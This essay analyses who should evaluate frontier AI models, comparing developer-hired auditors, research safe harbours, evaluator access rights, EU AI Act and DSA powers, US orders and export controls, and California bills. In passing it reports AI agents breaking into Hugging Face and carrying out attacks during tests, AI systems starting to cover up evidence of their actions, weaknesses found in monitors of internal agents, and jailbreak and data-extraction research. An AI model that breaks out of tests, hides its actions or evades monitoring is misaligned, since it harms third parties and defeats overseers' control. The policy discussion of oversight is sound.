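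The companies have since added some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December they agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, and aim to have the board committees meet by then. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards for the controls the auditor will check.

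The accord leaves open who may serve as an evaluator. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define the necessary qualifications, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but National Law Review also finds that the accord names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for what they must test. The Review partly defends this looseness on the grounds that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly go out of date.

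The phrase "operating as intended" may matter more than the missing definitions. If Heron's maker intends its controls only to stop the model from giving advice on explosives, an auditor could truthfully report that the controls are operating as intended, even though Heron ranks callers with strong accents too low. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, similarly complained, in remarks quoted by MercoPress, that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety".

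### The party judged picks the judge

The main objection to the developers' view is that a company under assessment should not choose its assessor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord brings in an outsider, but no common auditor appointed by the government. A developer could exploit this without bribery or lying. Desai imagines an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, does its tests and writes a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. She thinks the evaluator's objectivity would deserve scrutiny if it had also helped to design the controls.

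OpenAI's rule that an evaluator's fee doesn't depend on the result answers only part of this objection, because the evaluator may still want to please the developer in the hope of being invited back. Defenders of the developers' view can reply by appealing to reputation, liability, insurance and competition.

A developer that uses a lenient evaluator to hide problems will look very bad if the truth comes out, and nobody will believe the reports of an evaluator known for leniency. This reply assumes that people can tell a strict evaluation from a lenient one, which is why Desai would have reports state their scope, methods and limits. It also assumes that bad results eventually become public, which is less likely when the developer has to approve the report.

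Liability would give even a company that didn't care about its reputation a reason to test, provided it expected to pay for the harm it caused. Suppose Heron's maker could spend $3 million on a longer test that would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, and that the accident would do $1 billion of damage. The test would reduce the expected damage by $10 million, far more than its cost. But if victims could recover only a fifth of their losses, because they couldn't prove that Heron was at fault or because the company ran out of money, the test would save the company only $2 million, and a company that considered only its own costs would skip it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that reducing the risks would take "robust legal liability" as well as regulation, and that the American public bears the costs of developers' unsafe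 decisions. If he is right, the argument that liability would make developers test enough depends on law that the United States has yet to make.

An insurer that would have to pay for accidents has good reason to demand proper tests before it sells a policy, and a developer cannot easily win it over with a favourable report. This would work only if developers needed insurance and the insurer could see enough of the model to set a price and estimate the chance of accidents that may never have happened before. An insurer is also an outsider, so a developer that needed a policy would already have given up some of its control over who examines its model.

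Competition might also keep developers honest, since customers can move to a rival with a better safety record, but this assumes that the customers are the ones harmed. A bank has a strong reason to switch if a model leaks its accounts, but less reason if the model helps a stranger attack a hospital. Competition also rewards the company that releases first, and Pascal blames the race between developers for unsafe decisions. Evaluators compete too, and one that insists on 20 business days and grey-box access may lose the job to one that accepts four days and black-box access.

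## The view that independent evaluators should have a right of access

Many researchers think evaluators should be able to test models without the developer's invitation, and they make two different demands. The first is that developers should not sue or ban people who test publicly available models in good faith. The second is that developers should be required to give qualified outsiders access to their unreleased models, staff and records. In Hohfeld's terms, the first demand is for a protected liberty and the second is for a claim.

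### Freedom to test public models

AI companies' terms of service often forbid what a safety tester needs to do. In early 2024 this was true of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney, according to Shayne Longpre and colleagues, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A researcher who broke the terms could lose her account and had no formal way to appeal. That risk alone may deter someone whose other work depends on the account.

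Two American statutes add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and a company might argue that a researcher who breaks its terms has no authorisation. When The New York Times sued OpenAI, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Security researchers won an exemption, and others petitioned for a similar one for research on AI bias. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, largely because it thought the obstacles to this research came from companies' control over their own platforms. If so, changing copyright law would do little to help a researcher whose account a company has closed.

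Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments, called safe harbours. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows the usual rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend the researcher's account. Hohfeld's distinction between having a liberty and being owed a duty helps to explain why researchers need both. A company that only promises not to sue gives researchers a liberty to test the model, but it can still prevent the testing by closing their accounts. The technical safe harbour puts the company under a duty not to close them.

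Research can be hard to tell from an attack because a thief might do much the same things. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) recounts an October 2024 workshop where Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described getting models to output personal information from their training data and stealing parts of a commercial model. The safe-harbour proposal therefore protects only researchers who obey the law, avoid harming users, report their findings responsibly and can justify their actions in court if necessary.

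Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a security researcher had acted in good faith, so the researcher has little more than the company's permission. Longpre and colleagues would rather have independent third parties help review access applications and suspensions that may be unfair.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security research to "academic model safety research". Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed stress testing but made no explicit legal promise. Nearly a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. The rules for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not allow researchers to jailbreak the models,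 even to look for threats to American national security.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up by Longpre and colleagues, covers what should happen after a researcher finds a flaw. It proposes a standard form for reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a shared channel for sending a report to every company it concerns. The shared channel matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

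A safe harbour places little burden on developers and would let thousands of people look for flaws. But it covers only what they can already access, so it would not have helped anyone test Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it.

### The evaluators' letter

In September 2026, evaluators published a letter setting out minimum conditions for their work. They called for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. Reuters reports that more than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

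In public, the companies already accept much of the first condition. Amodei has said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI has promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

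Even a developer that keeps its promise will want to keep its trade secrets out of the report. Suppose an evaluator finds that Heron ranks callers with strong accents too low because its maker trained it on recordings from one particular call centre. The evaluator can publish the flaw without revealing a secret. The cause might be a trade secret, but publishing it would help ambulance services guess which other callers Heron ranks wrongly. Evaluators have much less control over their findings if the developer alone decides what to redact, so a neutral referee for disputed redactions might be a sensible addition.

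Advocates want broad access because some of the risk lies outside the model. A developer that uses AI agents in its own work needs to notice when one misbehaves, and testing the model alone can't show whether it would. A METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported a similar result after three weeks at OpenAI. An evaluator who could only query the finished models could not have found these weaknesses.

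A developer can retaliate against an evaluator simply by not inviting it back. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Such retaliation is hard to prove, since the developer can say that it preferred another firm. A rule against retaliation would therefore achieve less than a right of access, which would take away the developer's means of retaliating.

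The developer's staff may need protection too. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it said were breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that. Whoever is right, employees who think a conversation could get them fired will not tell an evaluator much. The companies are also discussing whether their own employees should watch embedded evaluators, to stop the evaluators from taking secrets to rivals. That might protect the secrets, but a nervous engineer is unlikely to speak freely in front of a colleague.

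Another safeguard would bar evaluators from doing other significant business with the developers they assess. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. The rule would be hard on large consulting firms, which often help clients use the same models they might be asked to evaluate. It also would not cover individual evaluators who own shares in a developer or hope to work there.

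### What an investigation needs

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR described how outsiders could investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. Companies would log every case in which an AI agent acts against the intentions of its developer or user, and independent researchers would lead, or at least review in depth, the investigation of the worst cases. METR wants these researchers to find out what the agents did and what in their training led them to do it. The table shows which forms of access on METR's list would help most in answering each of the main questions.

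| Question | Access that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the agents do, and how did their reasoning change along the way? | Complete transcripts |
| Did they deceive people or collude with one another? | Complete transcripts; interviews with staff |
| Would they have done something worse in other circumstances? | The ability to run the same models in similar situations |
| Did a particular stage of training reinforce the behaviour? | A search of the training data for similar incidents |
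| Would the developer's planned fix remove the cause? | Ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes |

Running the models matters because a transcript records only one run. If an agent stole test answers when it had a password, an investigator can remove the password and see whether the agent looks for another way in. An AI model with written instructions about what to look for would search the training data, since no human team could read it all.

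The list goes well beyond an ordinary pre-release evaluation, and METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It suggests that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. METR documented 44 incidents in its review of four companies earlier in the year, which is too many to investigate in full.

Developers might more readily accept a duty to give evaluators access only after a serious incident than a general right of access. The duty would be somewhat like an innkeeper's duty to a traveller, except that an incident would trigger it instead of an application. It would therefore depend on someone noticing the incident. OpenAI took at least a week after the agents' first misbehaviour in July to discover that its own models were responsible. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of what they have done, and urged developers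 to guard their monitoring tools as closely as critical security systems. A right to read the records may not help evaluators much if the records are incomplete.

### The same models as the staff

*Model access for third-parties*, a post from the middle of 2026, makes a broader demand. It argues that outsiders who work on AI safety should be able to use the same models as the developer's own employees. Its list of outsiders includes evaluators, forecasters, grantmakers, academic groups and people who build defences against cyberattacks. It mostly leaves aside governments and rival developers, as well as the general public. The post gives five reasons why outsiders might fall behind, starting with the one it thinks most serious:

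- the developer never releases its best model, or releases it only to a few partners;
- it releases the model months after its own staff get it;
- the public version refuses requests that the internal version accepts;
- outsiders cannot afford to use the model as heavily as the staff do;
- the staff can fine-tune the model for their own tasks and outsiders cannot.

The argument about delay depends on how fast AI improves. Let U(t) be the number of times faster that someone works with the best model that exists at time t. If outsiders get each model d months late, the insiders' advantage is

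U(t) / U(t − d)

If the speedup from AI doubles every six months, insiders with a three-month lead in access always work about 1.4 times as fast as outsiders. If the growth itself speeds up, the same delay puts outsiders further behind each year. The post borrows a forecast in which insiders in June 2028 produce software 2.8 times as fast as they would without AI, while people three months behind produce it about twice as fast. The figures rise to 84 and 9 by February 2029, and to 1,700 and 84 by May 2029, when insiders are about twenty times as fast as outsiders.

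These numbers are very speculative. According to the post, they probably exaggerate the gap, because most outsiders would not be writing software. The point about delay depends on growth continuing to accelerate for years, not on the exact figures.

In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, this is a demand for withdrawal as well as access, since the outsiders want to keep what the model produces and use it in their own work. A right to inspect is quite different. One reply to the post points out that people who study models need other things, such as fine-tuning and a view of the model's internal workings, which an employee who uses the model to write code may never use. Someone could consistently support an evaluator's right to examine Heron while denying her a right to write grant applications with it.

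The two demands sometimes overlap. An evaluator who has to review a million lines of AI-written code may need an AI as good as the one that wrote them. Safeguards can also interfere with measurement. A METR employee wrote in the discussion that METR would struggle to measure Claude Fable's ability to do AI research if it could only ever test the model with its public safeguards. Apollo Research had no version without those safeguards at the time.

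Another participant thought METR should keep quiet about any special access it had, in case other organisations started pestering developers for the same. He reasoned that outsiders depend on developers' goodwill, so they should make granting access as little trouble as possible. Others disagreed strongly, because keeping quiet would mean that evaluators could not complain in public about access they lacked. Evaluators with a right of access would not need to keep quiet to preserve developers' goodwill.

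### A European precedent

Social media companies have also obstructed outside research, and the European Union responded by giving researchers a legal right to some of their data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act (2022) applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must let qualified researchers collect public data, such as posts and like counts. Researchers can also request data that is not public, through a procedure with several steps.

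1. The researcher applies to a national regulator, called a digital services coordinator. The coordinator of the country where the platform has its EU base takes the decision.
2. The coordinator vets the researcher, who must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and be able to keep the data secure. The project must need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to elections or to children, or the measures against it. The researcher must also agree to publish the results free of charge.
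3. If the application passes, the coordinator sends the platform a request for the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It may do so because it doesn't have the data, or because handing the data over would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to meet the request.
5. The coordinator decides whether to change the request.

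The platform can object on trade secret grounds but does not rule on the objection. In this respect the researcher is much better off than an evaluator whose contract gives the developer the final decision.

Enforcement has been slow. The procedure for non-public data opened only in October 2025, three years after the Act became law. That month the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers. Both cases concern public data, so we can learn little from them about how well the vetting for non-public data works.

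The EU has gone less far with AI models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. But an evaluator that a company does not choose has no procedure like Article 40's for seeking access.

Article 40 would need some changes to work for AI. A platform can hand over a copy of its data, while an evaluator has to run the model, often on the developer's own computers. Speed would also be a problem, because an objection and the coordinator's answer can take a month, and Mythos Preview went from first internal use to announcement in six weeks. Regulators could save time by vetting each evaluator once, in advance, instead of every project. The requirement of commercial independence would also exclude some capable firms.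 METR might well qualify as a research organisation, but Irregular and Accenture probably would not.

### Who would accredit the evaluators

If only qualified evaluators have a right of access, someone must decide who qualifies. If the developers decide, the right adds little to access by invitation. If established evaluators accredit one another, they might keep newcomers out, as Maine lobstermen did. A government regulator could decide, but many people who want independent evaluators also want them to be independent of governments.

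Koivula and Tlaie suggest German boiler inspection as a model. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It became the first TÜV, part of a system that now inspects cars and medical devices. Because the association insured the boilers, it would have lost money by passing a bad one. This gave it a financial reason to inspect carefully, which AI evaluators currently lack.

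An accreditor could check fairly easily whether someone had properly run an automated test, such as a standard set of questions, but it would be much harder to certify that a person has the judgment to interview engineers and find the gaps in a company's safety case. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, expects automated tests to be among the first that new evaluators run, and its guide for them concentrates on these tests.

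Accreditors would also have to look at evaluators' security. In August 2026, METR disclosed two incidents in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but an organisation with access to unreleased models would be a more attractive target.

### Money and numbers

METR says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and that it cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. Philanthropy provides most of its funding, and it has a small contract from the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months. This shows that an evaluator can operate without developers' money, at least if donors are very interested in its work. It is less clear that donors would support dozens of similar organizations. Suresh Venkatasubramanian,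 a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model".

METR accepts large amounts of free access to the models it tests. A developer could withdraw this access at any time, so METR is not completely independent of the companies, although it would presumably survive losing access from any one of them. A legal right of access could include the computing needed for the tests.

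Another solution would be a levy on developers, paid into a common fund that could choose the evaluators. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would contribute $50 million a year. The developer would still pay, but it could not reward a lenient evaluator with more work. A levy would need a law or unusual cooperation between rivals.

Money will not immediately produce enough evaluators. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR struggles to hire researchers despite its funds, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Elsewhere Barnes explains that METR needs people who understand the latest safety research, whom the frontier developers also want to hire.

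A rough calculation suggests how many evaluators a right of access would require. Four companies released 44 major models between January and mid-November 2026, or about 220 working days. If one team had spent 20 working days on each model, four teams could have tested them all. Separate teams for cyberattacks, biology, deception and loss of control would raise the number to sixteen. That seems achievable, even though few people can do the work. But the estimate leaves out unreleased models, internal monitoring and incidents, each of which could occupy a team for months.

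Work inside a developer is particularly demanding. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk staff. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and predicted that they would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. He still preferred six people to none. To protect their secrets, developers have discussed barring an evaluator at one company from working at another at the same time, which would worsen the shortage of evaluators.

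### To whom evaluators answer

A legal right to enter a private company would give evaluators considerable power, which raises the question of who could hold them to account for misusing it. METR's president, Chris Painter, says the organization is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", but the public cannot dismiss METR's directors or make it test for something it has overlooked.

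Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) points out that its staff includes former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that several of its main donors have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Hiring from AI companies is hard to avoid, because few other people know how to do the job. The donors' links could influence which risks METR looks for, since a donor who fears that AI will escape human control may not fund tests of how Heron treats callers with strong accents.

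Giving a right of access to many evaluators with different funders and concerns would reduce this problem, and published methods would let them check one another's work. The evaluators would still choose the questions, though, and the people affected by the models might have chosen different ones.

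## The view that governments should evaluate and be able to forbid release

Many people want public authorities to test powerful models themselves and keep dangerous ones off the market, partly because voters can remove a government but not METR's directors or a developer's board. Some developers agree up to a point. In June 2026 Anthropic said that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

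### The case for a public authority

An independent evaluator can ask to see a developer's training records, but only a state can fine the developer for refusing. A company that voluntarily tests for an extra month may also lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A law could remove that disadvantage by requiring every developer to do the same testing. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, thinks competition is now so fierce that firms may sell products they have not tested enough, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

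States can also back confidentiality with criminal law. A US federal official who reveals a company's trade secrets without authority commits a crime. Some of governments' own secrets would also help evaluators. Someone testing whether a model could help make a nerve agent would do better if she knew which steps most amateurs fail at, and much of that knowledge is classified.

The argument about voters is weaker than it seems, because citizens do not elect the head of a testing institute and few will choose a party for its policy on AI evaluations. Still, a legislature can replace the institute's head or change its instructions, and it has no such power over METR.

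Libnanews reports that Geoffrey Hinton proposed an international authority modelled on the regulation of medicines in an interview with the British press in November 2026. A company would have to present evidence of a model's benefits and possible harms before putting it on the market. In most countries, drug makers already have to show a regulator, usually through trials on patients, that a new medicine works and is safe enough before they can sell it.

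The most important part of this proposal is who bears the burden of proof. Many product-safety laws require the government to show that a product is dangerous before acting, while a drug-approval law requires the maker to show that the product is safe enough. Current tests often don't establish either about an AI model. In those cases, the model could be released under the first kind of law but not under the second.

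The comparison with drugs has limits. Libnanews points out that people can use a general model for very different tasks and give it new tools after its release. A regulator might approve Heron for sorting emergency calls, and an ambulance service might then connect it to the software that dispatches the vehicles. Time is also a problem, because the American drug regulator usually takes most of a year to review an ordinary new drug, and a frontier model could be out of date by then.

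In a letter on 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, they also want developers to begin by isolating frontier models from outside networks, under independent oversight. The proposed body would not decide which models go on sale, so it would have much less power than the authority Hinton wants.

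Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that they called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". LeCun's diagnosis is compatible with some regulation. If the problem is careless isolation of test systems, an inspector could find it without settling how dangerous the model is.

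### The European Union's powers

The European Union has the most extensive powers now in force. Its AI Act (2024) covers developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

1. Alerts. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can warn the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU.
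2. Documents. The European Commission's text of *Article 91* allows it to request documents and information to check whether a developer complies with the Act. It has to state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline.
3. Evaluation. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the documents do not settle whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. It first consults a board of representatives from the member states. It can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including the source code.
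4. Measures. The European Commission's text of *Article 93* allows it to request that a developer comply, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. Fines. Under Article 101, a developer that refuses any of these requests may have to pay up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, a ceiling that Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, also reports. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, 3 percent is €1.5 billion.

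The Act's repeated use of "request" makes these powers sound milder than they are. They are claims in Hohfeld's sense, backed by fines.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules on access. The European Commission may ask for the weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can specify how fast the model must respond during the test. It can also require the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the evaluators.

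The developer may send the Commission reasons for doubting an expert's independence or qualifications, but the Commission decides whom to appoint. When judging independence, the Commission looks at shared ownership and staff, and at any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, might therefore have trouble qualifying. Applying the rule strictly could exclude many of the people with the most experience of this work.

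The Commission can decide whether a test happens, who does it and how deep it goes. It is less free to publish the findings, since it and the experts must protect business secrets. The regulation also adds an emergency power to Article 93, which lets the Commission keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings. The Commission can use this power only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the Act. These two conditions may often occur together, because the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

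So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Virkkunen told reporters it went to about ten firms with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The Commission also sent them guidance on how an external evaluation should work.

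In October the Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over attacks their agents had carried out during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach, and some think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico, in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, expects this broad reading to lead to court battles.

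Even if the official is right, the Commission's powers over an unreleased model would start only after something had gone wrong. That is odd for a law that Virkkunen says is meant to keep untested and dangerous systems off the market. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that she has also said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not sell it. A company could follow that advice and still use the system internally.

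### What Washington asks for and what it has ordered

In January 2024 the US government began requiring some developers to report safety test results before release. The Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). President Trump revoked the executive order behind the requirement in January 2025.

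The government's testing agreements lasted longer because they were voluntary. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major models before and after release. The institute, part of the Commerce Department, has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agreements are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so CAISI needs the companies' permission to test, much as METR does.

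President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 is also voluntary. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe the procedure in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. Federal agencies first develop classified tests of models' skill at cyberattacks, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. After that, the developer and the government together choose some "trusted partners" who get the model before everyone else.

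The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and one early, unsigned version would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A developer that refuses faces no penalty, though Levi and colleagues warn that refusing could make it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. A company that sells a lot to the government may therefore not feel free to refuse.

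Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department in effect took two models off the market. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Public reports traced the letter to another American company, which had warned officials that researchers could get round the safeguards and make the models find and exploit unknown software flaws.

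A second letter on 26 June let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls altogether, and DW reports that Anthropic promised to restore Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

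It is doubtful that the department had this power. Export-control law mainly covers goods, software and technology that leave the country or reach foreigners. Mayer Brown's lawyers found no precedent for treating an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that authority before. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. But Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence about the models' abilities supported the department's fear of foreign military use.

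The letter gave the government something close to a veto over release but no right to inspect anything. Like the regulator that could forbid the sale of Heron, the government had to rely on whatever evidence others gave it.

The US government may be moving towards firmer rules. On 4 October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. Its recommendations are due at the start of February 2027. The force has already told companies that reporting security incidents is a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* points out that it is not clear how the government would check that companies comply, or what would happen to those that don't.

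### Britain, the American states and Congress

Britain's AI Security Institute also needs companies' permission to test their models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. Despite its money and skill, it has no right to test any particular model or to get enough time with one, and its check of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was incomplete.

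California's main law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53 (2025), requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and manage safety incidents, and to report critical incidents to the state. It does not give the state the right to inspect models or block their release. The law sets a high threshold for a catastrophe, something like 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The article also reports that Illinois and New York have similar laws.

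In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their work, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. About a week later he ordered state agencies to propose stronger measures, including a "kill switch". In 2024 he had vetoed a bill that would have required one.

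The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the result in November. The state would set standards, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Licensed evaluators would get sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A regulator would therefore see the equivalent of the passages that Anthropic removed from METR's report, though the public might still not be able to read them.

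Officials could also order a developer to shut down a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of it. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift it when the danger had passed. These provisions would become law only if the state legislature passed them, and its members could not introduce bills until 7 December.

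Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes three relevant proposals that members of Congress made in July 2026, around the time of the Hugging Face attack. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that had gone out of control. A bill from six House members of both parties would require security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. Senator Mark Warner wanted developers to submit their most powerful models to the NSA for testing before release. None of the three appears to have become law by mid-November, when Newsom was still attacking the federal government for failing to create any meaningful oversight.

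| Power | Status in late 2026 | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| EU demands for documents (Article 91) | In force and in use | Right to inspect, but only papers |
| EU evaluations (Article 92) | In force | Right to inspect |
| EU restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) and emergency measures | In force | Veto on release in the EU |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | In force | Request |
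| CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Signed in 2024, not binding | Request |
| US export-control letter to Anthropic | Withdrawn after 18 days | Veto on release, in effect |
| British institute's testing | Voluntary | Request |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Duty to publish and report; no right to inspect and no veto |
| California's November recommendations | Need legislation | Right to inspect, and a power to shut models down |
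| House bill on accredited audits | Proposed in July 2026 | Right to inspect, through private auditors |
| Warner's plan for NSA testing | Proposed in July 2026 | Right to inspect before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed in July 2026 | Power to shut down a model, but no veto on its release |

### Does compelled access take property?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A developer could argue that a law admitting inspectors takes part of its right to keep others off its property, and that a law requiring disclosure takes its trade secrets. Even if the developer won, the government would usually have to pay compensation but could still carry out the inspection.

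The developers' best precedent is *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). A California regulation let union organisers enter farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that this took the growers' property, even though the organisers' access was limited and they carried nothing away. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, the organisers had access without withdrawal, and the Court thought access alone was enough to require compensation.

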